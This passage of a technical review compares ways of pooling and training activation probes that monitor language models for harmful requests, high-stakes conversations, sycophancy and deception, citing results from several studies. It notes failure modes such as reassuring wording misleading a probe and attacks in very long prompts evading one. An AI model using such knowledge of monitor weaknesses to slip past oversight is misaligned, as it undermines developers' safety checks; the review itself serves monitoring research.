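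A streaming monitor checks a reply while the model is still writing it, but the labels describe entire conversations. The remaining design choice is how to train the window scores from those labels. Giving every window the label of its conversation mislabels the harmless openings of harmful conversations, as in the earlier example of two conversations that begin identically.

More generally, suppose a share r of the training conversations with a certain opening later turn harmful. If the probe assigns the opening a probability p, its average loss there is

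−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = r. This is a reasonable forecast of how the conversation will end, but it is the wrong output for a monitor that should block harmful content only once it appears.

Fitting the probe on finished conversations with one pooled score avoids the false labels, but training then never tests the score of a partial text. For instance, a mean-pooled probe can score openings too high as long as later tokens bring the final average down. A streaming monitor using this probe would raise an alarm before those tokens arrived.

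Cunningham and colleagues keep a loss for every window but weight the windows unequally:

L = Σ ωₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where ωₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(z̄ⱼ/τ).

Here y is the label of the conversation and ℓ is the ordinary loss for one window, which equals log(1 + e^(−z̄ₜ)) in a harmful conversation and log(1 + e^(z̄ₜ)) in a harmless one. The weights ωₜ add up to one, and windows with higher scores get larger weights. At the temperature they used, τ = 1, a window that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The following example compares this loss with equal weighting on conversations of three windows.

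| Label of the conversation | Window scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a harmless opening | −3, −3, 3 | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmful, but no window scores high | −3, −3, −3 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Harmless, with one stray high window | −3, −3, 3 | 1.05 | 3.03 |

In the first conversation, the probe correctly scores the opening as harmless and the later window as harmful. Equal weights still produce a large loss, which mostly pushes the probe to raise the opening's scores. Softmax weights almost remove that pressure. The probe still can't reduce its loss by scoring everything as harmless, as the second row shows. The weights always add up to one, so a harmful conversation keeps its full loss until some window scores high. In the third row, the stray window receives nearly all the weight, so the loss for a false alarm is about three times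 as large as under equal weighting. That suits a streaming monitor, where one alarm blocks everything that follows.

Weighting windows by the absolute value of their scores would not work as well, because windows that the probe confidently scores as harmless would also receive high weight. The loss would again penalise the probe for scoring a harmless opening correctly.

The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real user chats. Adding either windows or softmax weights to the training improved the results, and using both worked best. With activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

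Performance improved as the training window grew from one token to around 16, then declined with longer windows. During testing, the probe used its running average whatever the training window. A window of around 16 tokens was therefore best for training in that set-up, but it may not be the best amount of smoothing in deployment.

Two other losses are closer to how a streaming monitor operates. The first trains on the highest window probability so far, which determines whether an alarm has already sounded. The second starts with the separate window probabilities and gradually moves to that running maximum. Both did worse than the softmax-weighted loss. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a maximum passes the gradient through only one position, which can make training difficult.

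The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on scientific requests. In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the final decision uses a weighted combination of both scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually leads to extra computation rather than a refusal.

### Asking for several high windows

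The softmax weights let the probe rely on whichever window best separates the two classes, and a technical term may be enough to separate them. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a novelist who wants believable names for fictional diseases and mentions "Neo-Ebola". The probe from Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged the request. Harmless expert conversations are full of such terms, and He and colleagues argue that adding more such conversations to the training data isn't enough, because the earlier probe's training data already included many.

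Their method changes the loss in two ways. It keeps the 16-token windows but averages the eight highest window scores and computes one loss for that average. It also penalizes variation among the window scores of harmless conversations, giving more weight to higher-scoring windows. This penalty is close to zero when the scores are low and even, and larger when there is a sharp spike. Harmful conversations are exempt because evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Extending the penalty to them lowered performance.

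He and colleagues describe the first change as requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict, but those windows can all owe their high scores to the same token. A window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. If one token scores 32 and the rest score zero, 16 windows average 2, and the eight highest can all contain that token. Averaging the top eight spreads the training signal over more text than using a single window would, but it is the variance penalty that directly counters isolated spikes.

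To compare probes at low false positive rates, He and colleagues mostly use a variant of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. It averages recall over that range, giving the part from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the part from 1% to 10%. A random probe scores about 2% and a perfect one 100%. The table gives results for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The seven chemistry test sets differ only in their harmless texts, and the middle column shows the set whose harmless texts are chemistry questions from real users.

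| Probe | Chemical weapons, average of seven sets | Against harmless chemistry questions | General high-stakes situations, average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7% | 30.6% | 67.1% |
| Softmax-weighted scores | 67.0% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| Attention | 75.1% | 52.3% | 69.7% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 70.1% | 64.4% | 62.8% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 78.9% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
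| Segment-level coherence | 81.7% | 68.0% | 66.5% |

Mean pooling is clearly the worst rule for chemical weapons but beats all three window-based probes on general high-stakes situations. Length is a plausible reason. The weapons conversations average around 3,000 tokens and the general ones around 300, so averaging dilutes a brief harmful passage far more in the weapons conversations. The difference can't be attributed to length alone, because the two groups also differ in subject and in how precisely their creators defined the labels, and the probes read different parts of each layer.

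The new method's advantage over the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe is modest in chemistry. For Llama, the 2.8-point gap is about the size of the variation between training runs. The advantage is more convincing on Qwen3-8B, at 76.2% against 73.5%, and is about 3.5 points on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Cunningham and Wei helped develop both methods, so the baseline is less likely to have been poorly implemented.

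The gains were much larger in biology. On Llama, the average over two test sets rose from 65.4% for the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe to 82.2%. Most of the increase came from averaging the top eight windows, which reached 78.8% without the penalty. He and colleagues also report a gain of 35.55% in recall at a 1% false positive rate. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report alongside it equals the difference between the two averages before rounding.

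The size of the biology gain depends heavily on the test set. On a set that pairs harmful conversations with ordinary user chats, the probe that takes the highest attention-weighted window scored 93.4% and segment-level coherence scored 96.0%. On an in-house set where both the harmful and the harmless conversations are about biology, they scored 19.6% and 68.3%. The advantage on the in-house set also varies by language model. The softmax-weighted probe was 14.8 points behind segment-level coherence on Llama but less than one point behind on Gemma-2-9B. Segment-level coherence seems most useful when harmless texts share the vocabulary of harmful ones, which is the problem it was meant to address.

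Smoothing doesn't stop probes from flagging innocent text that contains suspicious terms. He and colleagues generated 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, each containing a word associated with biological weapons. Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests. Segment-level coherence beat the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B, though another probe did better still. Most probes also flagged players asking for advice on a game about spreading a virus. Suspicious terms recur throughout such a conversation, so many windows score high together and smoothing cannot distinguish it from a harmful one.

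## Learning which tokens to weight

Reading only the last token, averaging and taking the maximum all fix in advance how a token's weight depends on its position or score. Attention pooling learns the weights from the labelled examples, along with the direction that scores the tokens. The developer then doesn't need to know where in a text the evidence will be, but the probe has to learn this from training data that may be scarce or unlike the texts it later monitors.

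### How attention pooling works

An attention probe computes two scores for each token. The query vector q gives a query score, aₜ = q·hₜ, which a softmax turns into the token's weight αₜ. The value vector v, which corresponds to w in an ordinary linear probe, gives the token score, sₜ = v·hₜ. The pooled score is the weighted average, S = Σ αₜsₜ.

In a made-up example, a text has three tokens with activations (0, 0), (3, 1) and (−2, 3), and the probe has v = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1). The token scores are 0, 3 and −2, and the query scores are 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials of the query scores are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which sum to 23.80, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The weighted sum of the token scores is 0.11 × 3 − 0.84 × 2, or about −1.35. With a threshold of 0, the attention probe would not flag the text, but the plain mean of the token scores (0.33) or their maximum (3) would.

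In a similar example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" had a high token score, but the largest weights went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. Learned weights can therefore account for context that the maximum token score would ignore. A user can also exploit this by adding reassuring words. McKenzie and colleagues found that ethical-sounding language, as in "responsible money laundering", could mislead their probe.

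Changing only the query in the three-token example reproduces several of the fixed rules.

| Query q | Weights | Result | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | Mean |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.29, 0.52, 0.19 | 1.18 | Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 |
| (10, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 3.00 | Maximum, almost exactly |
| (0, 1) | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | −1.35 | None of the fixed rules |
| (0, 10) | 0, 0, 1 | −2.00 | Score of the token with the highest query score |

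A long query vector puts nearly all the weight on one token, but that token has the highest score only if the query points in the same direction as the value vector. Softmax weighting is the special case q = v/φ, in which one learned vector determines both the weights and the scores.

The table omits last-token reading because the query scores depend only on the tokens' activations, not their positions. An ordinary attention probe can favour the last token only if its activation is distinctive, as an end-of-turn marker's might be. The research group EleutherAI therefore adds a term m·t to each query score, where t is the token's position and m is learned. At m = 0.1, a token gets 2.7 times the weight of one ten places earlier, other things being equal. As m grows, the probe approaches last-token reading.

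EleutherAI initializes the query at zero, and *ReLope* (2026), which uses a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, initializes it near zero. Both probes therefore start at or close to mean pooling and move away from it only as far as training on the labels changes the query.

The extra computation is tiny compared with that of a second language model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate 16,384 operations per token for their attention probe and 8,192 for mean pooling. Kramár and colleagues point out that a streaming monitor doesn't have to recompute the softmax after every new token. It can keep running totals of e^(aₜ)sₜ and e^(aₜ) and divide the first by the second.

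### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared their six pooling rules on the same task, detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They trained each probe on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and used the same rule in training and testing. GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 messages of roughly 20 to 200 words in English, French, German and Hindi. The researchers discarded ambiguous messages and ones that a simple word-count classifier could classify from words such as "minor".

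They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, whose test splits contained 2,984 chatbot conversations, 1,513 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, 734 examples of tool use, 604 medical transcriptions, 540 texts about mental health and 86 doctor–patient dialogues. Half of each set was high-stakes. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o in particular labels as high-stakes, although the researchers' own annotations of a subset mostly matched its labels.

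The attention, softmax-weighted and mean probes performed similarly and beat the other three. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but the softmax-weighted probe did slightly better on the test sets, where the attention probe averaged 0.916. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The maximum probe and the rolling-window probe, which used a 40-token window, came close to the top three only on the doctor–patient dialogues, the smallest test set.

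McKenzie and colleagues explain this by arguing that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and only the three leading rules use them all. That is a reason to read the whole text, but it doesn't show that the weights have to be learned, since mean pooling weights every token equally and still came close to attention.

Recall was also low at strict thresholds, despite the high AUROCs. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is adequate as a standalone monitor if every false alarm affects a user. They recommend using the probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable because an alarm only triggers a further check.

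### Matching the better fixed rule

EleutherAI tested attention probes on a wider range of tasks, using activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. One group of datasets covered topics including jailbreaks, news categories, bank queries and occupations in biographies. The other came from *Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier study of what individual neurons represent. Mean pooling generally did better than last-token reading on the first group and worse on the second.

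On the first group, a probe with eight attention heads mostly beat the mean, but a single head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the second group, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token, and the results were noisy. This is a little disappointing because EleutherAI's position term makes last-token reading a special case of the attention probe, although a probe that can represent the best rule doesn't necessarily learn it.

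EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever fixed rule suits the dataset, which still makes them useful to a developer who doesn't know which rule to choose. It also found that mean probes, one of its baselines, did better when trained with LBFGS, an optimiser that suits small problems, than with AdamW, the usual optimiser for neural networks. Attention probes with eight heads always beat the AdamW-trained mean probes but only usually beat the LBFGS-trained ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained all their probes with AdamW, so the optimiser could partly explain the small lead of attention probes over mean probes on their development data.

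Bajwa and Poesio also tested attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the results with their logistic-regression results for the two fixed rules, again on data unlike the training data.

| Behaviour | AUROC, last token | AUROC, mean | AUROC, attention | Recall at 1% false positives, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 5.0% |
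| Deception | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| Average of the three | 0.701 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 5.9% |

Attention pooling never ranks last, and for sycophancy it beats both fixed rules. In one sycophantic reply, it put 0.38 of its weight on the word that repeated the user's mistaken answer, although no one had specified which word to weight. Equal weights in a reply of a dozen tokens would give that word 0.08.

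Averaged over the three behaviours, mean pooling did slightly better than attention, although the choice of layer may have helped it. On any single behaviour, mean pooling scored at most 0.036 below the best of the three rules, compared with 0.037 for attention. For sycophancy, the last-token probe fitted by the difference of averages did better than all three rules.

The high-stakes results suggest that learned weights may fit the training data too closely. On held-out synthetic messages, the attention probe caught 94.4% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, while the mean probe caught 86.2%. On real conversations, the attention probe had a lower AUROC than the mean probe, though it still caught slightly more cases at the 1% false positive rate (7.3% against 5.1%).

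McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the same real conversations, far above Bajwa and Poesio's 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that McKenzie and colleagues' larger language model explains the gap. Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe averaged 0.887 over the six test sets on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Bajwa and Poesio used. Bajwa and Poesio also trained on fewer messages, removed the chat formatting and chose a relatively later layer. Such differences seem to matter much more than the choice between mean and attention pooling.

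### Choosing layers as well as tokens

The largest reported gains from learned weights come from probes that also choose among layers. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) combine the tokens within each layer of a language model into one vector, then combine the layers' vectors into one for a linear classifier. They test three methods of combining, using the same method at both stages.

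Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum in each dimension. A scoring gate is a form of attention pooling with one query per layer and another for combining the layers. Multi-head self-attention compares every token with every other token and computes new vectors before pooling them. On Llama-3.2-3B, direct pooling adds about 3,000 parameters, the gate 100,000, and self-attention 35 million.

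The table gives F1 scores for detecting toxic or unsafe prompts in two public datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

| Training and test data | Language model | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| ToxicChat | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
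| Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

The order is the same in every row and also held for sentiment and emotion. The gate raised accuracy from 69.2% to 84.6% on an emotion dataset. It added only one percentage point on film reviews, where direct pooling already reached 94.1%.

These results don't show how much the choice of tokens contributed. Direct pooling averages or takes maxima over the layers as well as the tokens, so the gate could outperform it by giving more weight to useful layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro analyze the weights by layer and find that, for toxic prompts, the weight is spread over a broad range of later layers. They didn't include a probe that averaged the tokens at the single best layer, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

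The gate's formula gives another reason to doubt that it works by finding a few decisive tokens. It limits every query score to between −1 and 1 before the softmax, so no token can weigh more than e², or about 7.4, times as much as another. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one token can receive at most about 7% of the weight, which makes the gate closer to a mildly adjusted average than to a maximum.

Self-attention doesn't have this limitation, but besides weighting tokens, it lets the probe combine information from different tokens before classifying. It is also slower than the gate. Processing a ToxicChat prompt took 26 milliseconds with no probe, 31 with the gate and 40 with self-attention.

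### What can go wrong in training

The results on new data in the table don't support the objection that attention pooling's extra parameters make it easier to overfit. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat, the F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 20.2 points with direct pooling, 15.7 with the gate and 11.6 with self-attention, so the probe with the most parameters lost the least. But WildGuardMix has about 89,000 examples. Their smallest dataset had 7,000, and they say the minimum needed is unclear.

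McKenzie and colleagues varied the amount of training data. Mean pooling performed best on small datasets, and attention and softmax weighting outperformed it only once there was enough data. Softmax weighting has no more parameters than the mean, so the number of parameters can't be the only reason these two rules need more data. Both let the token weights change during training, so errors in the learned direction can also put weight on the wrong tokens.

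The gradient shows why the weights can be hard to learn. If token t's query score rises slightly, the pooled score changes at the rate

αₜ(sₜ − S).

In a positive example, training therefore raises the weight of tokens that score above the current average and lowers the weight of the rest. The factor αₜ makes the change small for tokens with little weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each starts with a weight of 0.001, so a single informative token has very little influence at first. Once one token has nearly all the weight, S almost equals that token's score. The rate is then close to zero for every token, and the probe can get stuck on that token.

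Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained very small language models on simple synthetic stories, then trained probes on about 250,000 stories to recover labels such as topic or theme. Averaging activations across tokens did poorly. They think this was because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax pooling often concentrated its weight on a single token. A third rule, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight without a softmax, "performed best by far".

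The paper doesn't report scores for the three rules, so the size of the difference is unknown. The third rule spreads the weight over more tokens, but it is also a different kind of classifier. With a learned vector p and a linear classifier v, each token contributes (p·hₜ)(v·hₜ)/n. The weights can be negative and needn't add up to one, and multiplying two scores lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a linear score can't represent. Its success might come from this flexibility as much as from the wider spread of weight. Still, a rule that uses a single token seems a poor fit for a property of a whole story, such as its theme.

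Rare positives make the problem worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared single-head attention with mean pooling for predicting safety labels, on six language models and two datasets. When the classes were unbalanced, attention was consistently worse, with large gaps in AUROC. Balancing the classes helped substantially. The paper attributes this to attention having to learn which tokens to pool. If evidence of the rarer class seldom appears, training provides little signal for learning to attend to it. These probes read each activation's angular distances to 600 reference points instead of the activation itself, so the gap might differ for an ordinary probe.

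Tyagi and Heimersheim saw a similar pattern with ordinary activations in their spam experiments. Attention probes had a lower AUROC with a handful of positive examples and 1,750 negative ones, but often had high recall when the classes were balanced. The training method may partly explain this. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rarer class more weight in the loss for linear probes, but mention no such correction for attention probes. A developer with few positive examples should probably balance the classes before concluding that attention pooling doesn't work.

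The performance of attention probes also depends on their random initialisation, which is why Bajwa and Poesio average scores over three training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of their probe designs, changing only the random seed. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss instead of the median one reduced a weighted error rate on the test data by 0.008 on average across the designs. The difference between the best design and a mean-pooled linear probe was 0.039, so the seed is worth checking but matters less than the design.

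Methods other than attention can also be sensitive to training choices. Across about 100 settings on ToxicChat, Meyoyan and Del Corro's direct pooling and scoring gate both ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 in the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a probe ranks positives. The learning rate caused most of this variation. Self-attention varied less, from about 0.75 to 0.90.

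### Weights learned on short texts

The tokens in a text share a fixed total weight, so a query that works on short texts may not pick out the right token in long ones. Suppose one token's query score is 5 higher than every other token's, and the others are all equal. That token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 50 tokens but only 3% in a text of 5,000. To give it the same share in the longer text, the query would need a larger norm or would have to separate the tokens better, and training on short texts doesn't encourage either.

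A moderate increase in length isn't always a problem. McKenzie and colleagues trained on messages of up to about 200 words and tested on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and attention was still among the best rules. Much longer texts pose a serious risk. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones. They suggest that attention probes may still be the best choice where deployed texts closely resemble the training data.

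## Does a probe fitted at one position work at another?

A probe fitted on last tokens can monitor every token of a stream only if the direction that separates the two classes at the last token also separates them at other tokens. Matched comparisons can't test whether it does.

### Why the best direction can change

Sadeghi and Becker build their probes on the Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for the direction that best separates two classes:

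w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, and Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much activations vary among examples of the same class. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on dimensions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. If the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

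The class averages and the covariance can both differ between positions. Suppose activations have two dimensions. At the last token, the class averages differ by 1 in each dimension, and the within-class variance is 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second. The best direction is (1, 0.25), with an AUROC of 0.79. At a token in the middle of the text, the averages differ by the same amounts but the variances are swapped. The best direction there is (0.25, 1), which also gives 0.79, while the last-token direction gives 0.67. If the difference in the first dimension also has the opposite sign at the middle token, the last-token direction gives 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

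A change of position can also raise or lower the scores of both classes by the same amount. This does not change the AUROC at any single position, but it can affect a maximum over positions. If one kind of token scores high in every text, the maximum may come from that token instead of from one that helps distinguish the classes.

Sometimes a probe fails at a new position because the activations there don't yet contain the information it was trained to detect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives an example in which last-token probes confidently label words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false before the sentence has stated anything. No other direction would do better at those words, so a poor result at a new position doesn't by itself show that the direction has changed. A fair test also needs a probe fitted at the new position, to show how much of the information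 can be recovered there.

### Last-token directions scored on every token

Sadeghi and Becker tested using a last-token direction to score every token. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness data were 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. The sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, each cut to 120 words.

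They estimated the directions on half of the data. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so they added a multiple of the identity matrix to it:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

A very large λ gives the plain difference of averages. Each scoring method used the λ that worked best for it on one held-out split, and the methods were then compared on a second held-out split.

The baseline fitted the direction at the last token and applied it there. The max-pooled version kept the last-token directions but scored every token and took the highest score. The mean-pooled version averaged the activations and re-estimated the direction from those averages. Both pooled versions used only the answer tokens in TruthfulQA and all the review tokens in Yelp.

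| Concept | Model | AUROC, last token | Change with the maximum, direction not refitted | Change with the mean, direction refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
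| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, all six losses under the maximum were significant, but the only significant changes under the mean were the losses for truthfulness on Llama and Gemma.

Sadeghi and Becker think the loss in the table shows that a last-token direction doesn't transfer to scoring every token. They warn against using the table to reject max pooling, because they tested it only with a last-token direction. They think a direction fitted on all tokens might do better.

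The max-pooled version changed the pooling rule as well as the positions, so even the conclusion about transfer needs some care. A direction could separate the classes at each position and still do worse with max-pooling if some kinds of token score high in every text or if longer texts produce higher maxima. Applying the last-token direction at one other fixed position would have isolated the effect of position.

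The transfer was also partly successful. Taking the maximum over tokens gave AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.940, which is 78% to 91% of the last-token probe's advantage over chance. Some of that may come from the last token, which the maximum includes.

In all three models, truthfulness probes lost more performance than sentiment probes. This would be expected if early tokens get confident scores before there is enough of the answer to be true or false, because taking the maximum keeps the highest score. Sentiment would be less affected, since a word like "awful" usually has its sentiment as soon as it appears.

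### Last tokens of different kinds

The last tokens of two texts can also be very different positions. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* used activations from the prompts and reasoning of seven models to predict whether the models' final responses would be harmful. It trained one set of probes on texts placed in a template for asking the model whether the text was harmful, and another on the models' own prompts and reasoning, which are much closer to the test inputs.

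Averaged over the seven models, the last-token probes had an AUROC of 0.705 when trained on the template and 0.855 when trained on the models' own reasoning. Max-pooled probes had averages of 0.921 and 0.960. The last-token probes gained almost four times as much from realistic training data, probably in part because the end of a question about harm is a poor substitute for the end of a chain of reasoning. A pooled probe uses many kinds of token in both cases, so it depends less on the last token.

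However, the labels changed along with the positions. The template data kept the original dataset's labels, while the models' own reasoning was labeled by how each model had behaved. The trend also didn't hold for the two Gemma models, whose last-token probes did slightly worse after training on the models' own reasoning.

When the researchers applied last-token probes throughout the reasoning, the predicted probability of a harmful response changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The model's real chance of giving a harmful response is unlikely to change that much with each token. Some of this movement is probably noise that any single-token probe would show, but applying a direction fitted on one kind of token to many others would add to it.

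### From an appended word to the end of an answer

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes transfer between two single token positions, without pooling. They had three small models answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probes learned to predict, from the activation at that word, whether it was the right verdict on the answer. They then removed the word and applied the same probes, without retraining, to the last token of the answer.

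They also trained separate probes at the end of the answer, which show how much information about correctness that position holds. The table gives the AUROCs of their neural-network probes on held-out questions.

| Model | Fitted and read at the appended word | Fitted at the appended word, read at the end of the answer | Fitted and read at the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.759 | 0.703 | 0.769 |
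| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 | Not significant | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 | Not significant | 0.615 |

On Gemma, the transferred probe beat chance by about three quarters as much as a probe fitted at the end of the answer. On Llama, the transferred probe failed even though there was a strong signal at the end of the answer. The signal there was weaker on Qwen, so the probe's failure on that model is less informative.

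The linear probes transferred less well on Gemma. Logistic regression reached 0.639 and the Fisher discriminant 0.587, while the difference of averages was not significantly better than chance. On Llama, the Fisher discriminant and the difference of averages both reached about 0.56. No probe transferred on Qwen. The significance test was one-sided, so "not significant" could mean that a probe was at chance or ranked the answers backwards.

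The failures are weaker evidence against a shared direction than they appear, because the label's meaning changes with the position. At the appended word, a positive example is either a correct answer followed by "True" or a wrong answer followed by "False". Bhandari and colleagues balanced the four combinations of answer and appended word, so the answer's correctness predicts the label only in combination with that word.

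A linear probe therefore gains nothing from a direction that represents only the answer's correctness, even if the model has one at that position. But at the end of the answer, there is no verdict to judge, so the probe has to detect correctness alone. These probes could fail even if Llama represents correctness along the same direction at both positions.

The success on Gemma is then the more surprising result. Perhaps Gemma represents the correctness of an answer and the correctness of a verdict on an answer in similar ways. A cleaner test would train probes at the appended word to predict only whether the answer is correct, then apply them at the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues propose the first step, training these probes, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the position.

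### Fitting on many tokens and reading one

The reverse mismatch occurs when a developer trains a probe on activations averaged over each text and later uses it to score individual tokens. Averaging removes the variation between tokens, so the probe can put heavy weight on features that are very noisy at any single token.

For example, suppose each text has 100 tokens and there are two features, each with a mean that differs by 1 between the classes. The first feature has a variance of 1 between texts but is constant within a text. The second varies independently from token to token with a variance of 25, so its average over 100 tokens has a variance of 0.25. The Fisher direction fitted on averages gives the second feature four times the weight of the first and reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on averages. The same direction reaches only 0.57 on a single token, because the second feature's noise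 is no longer averaged out. A direction fitted on single tokens would give that feature very little weight and reach 0.76.

Fitting the probe on individual tokens avoids this problem, because the covariance then includes the variation between tokens. The difference of averages doesn't use the covariance, so if all texts have the same length, averaging within each text first gives exactly the same direction as pooling all the tokens.

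There is little direct evidence on the reverse mismatch in transformers. Sadeghi and Becker also estimated directions from averaged activations and scored them by the maximum, but they report only that this was never better than reading the last token. No one seems to have fitted a probe on averages and then read it at one fixed token.

The closest positive result comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and steering models towards them. For each concept, they averaged the activations over all tokens in 72 texts that contained it and in 72 that did not, and took the difference between the two averages. They then used this difference to score every token of each new text and kept the highest score. This was among the best methods for detecting concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

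This combination, which Sadeghi and Becker left out, supports their caution about blaming max pooling. Because the method uses a difference of averages, this is also close to a test of training on mean-pooled activations and then scoring individual tokens. But AxBench includes concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which particular words usually reveal. A direction may transfer between tokens more easily for a landmark than for a property such as deception, which may show only in how an answer relates to information represented in the model.

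### A full grid of positions

The most informative experiment would fit a probe at every position and test each probe at every other position. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues did this in *Under the Hood* (2018) for an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in an internal state. No one seems to have published the same experiment for a transformer language model.

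Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers to read from this state whether the main verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. In the test sentences, five words separated the subject from the verb, and one of them was a noun of the opposite number, like "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets is". They fitted one classifier at each word from the subject to the verb, then tested every classifier at every position.

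In sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, the classifiers mostly did well at the positions where they were fitted. Classifiers fitted at the subject or the verb did badly at other positions, but those fitted at the words in between worked well at one another's positions, and their accuracy changed little even at the misleading noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, one around the subject and another that holds the information over the following words.

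The same paper includes a version of the reverse mismatch. Before fitting a classifier for each position, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a single classifier on the states at all words and applied it at each word. It was most accurate at or just after the subject and the verb, and less accurate in between. In the upper layer's memory cell, where the signal was strongest, its accuracy over all positions still averaged 0.91 for sentences that the model handled correctly.

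Classifiers fitted at single positions mostly did well between the subject and the verb, so the joint classifier probably missed information available there. The comparison isn't exact because the two experiments used different training sentences.

These results may not carry over to transformers. An LSTM has to keep the subject's number in its state at every word until it reaches the verb. A transformer can use attention to retrieve it from the subject's position, so the activations at the words in between may not contain it. A grid for a transformer could therefore have some positions where no probe works, as well as others where a probe needs a different direction.

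### One direction or several

The best evidence for a shared direction in a transformer comes from *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a sequence of moves. They then fitted 243 linear probes, each to detect whether a certain digit is already in a certain row, column or box. They fitted all the probes at the token that marks the end of the clues and applied them to later tokens in the solution.

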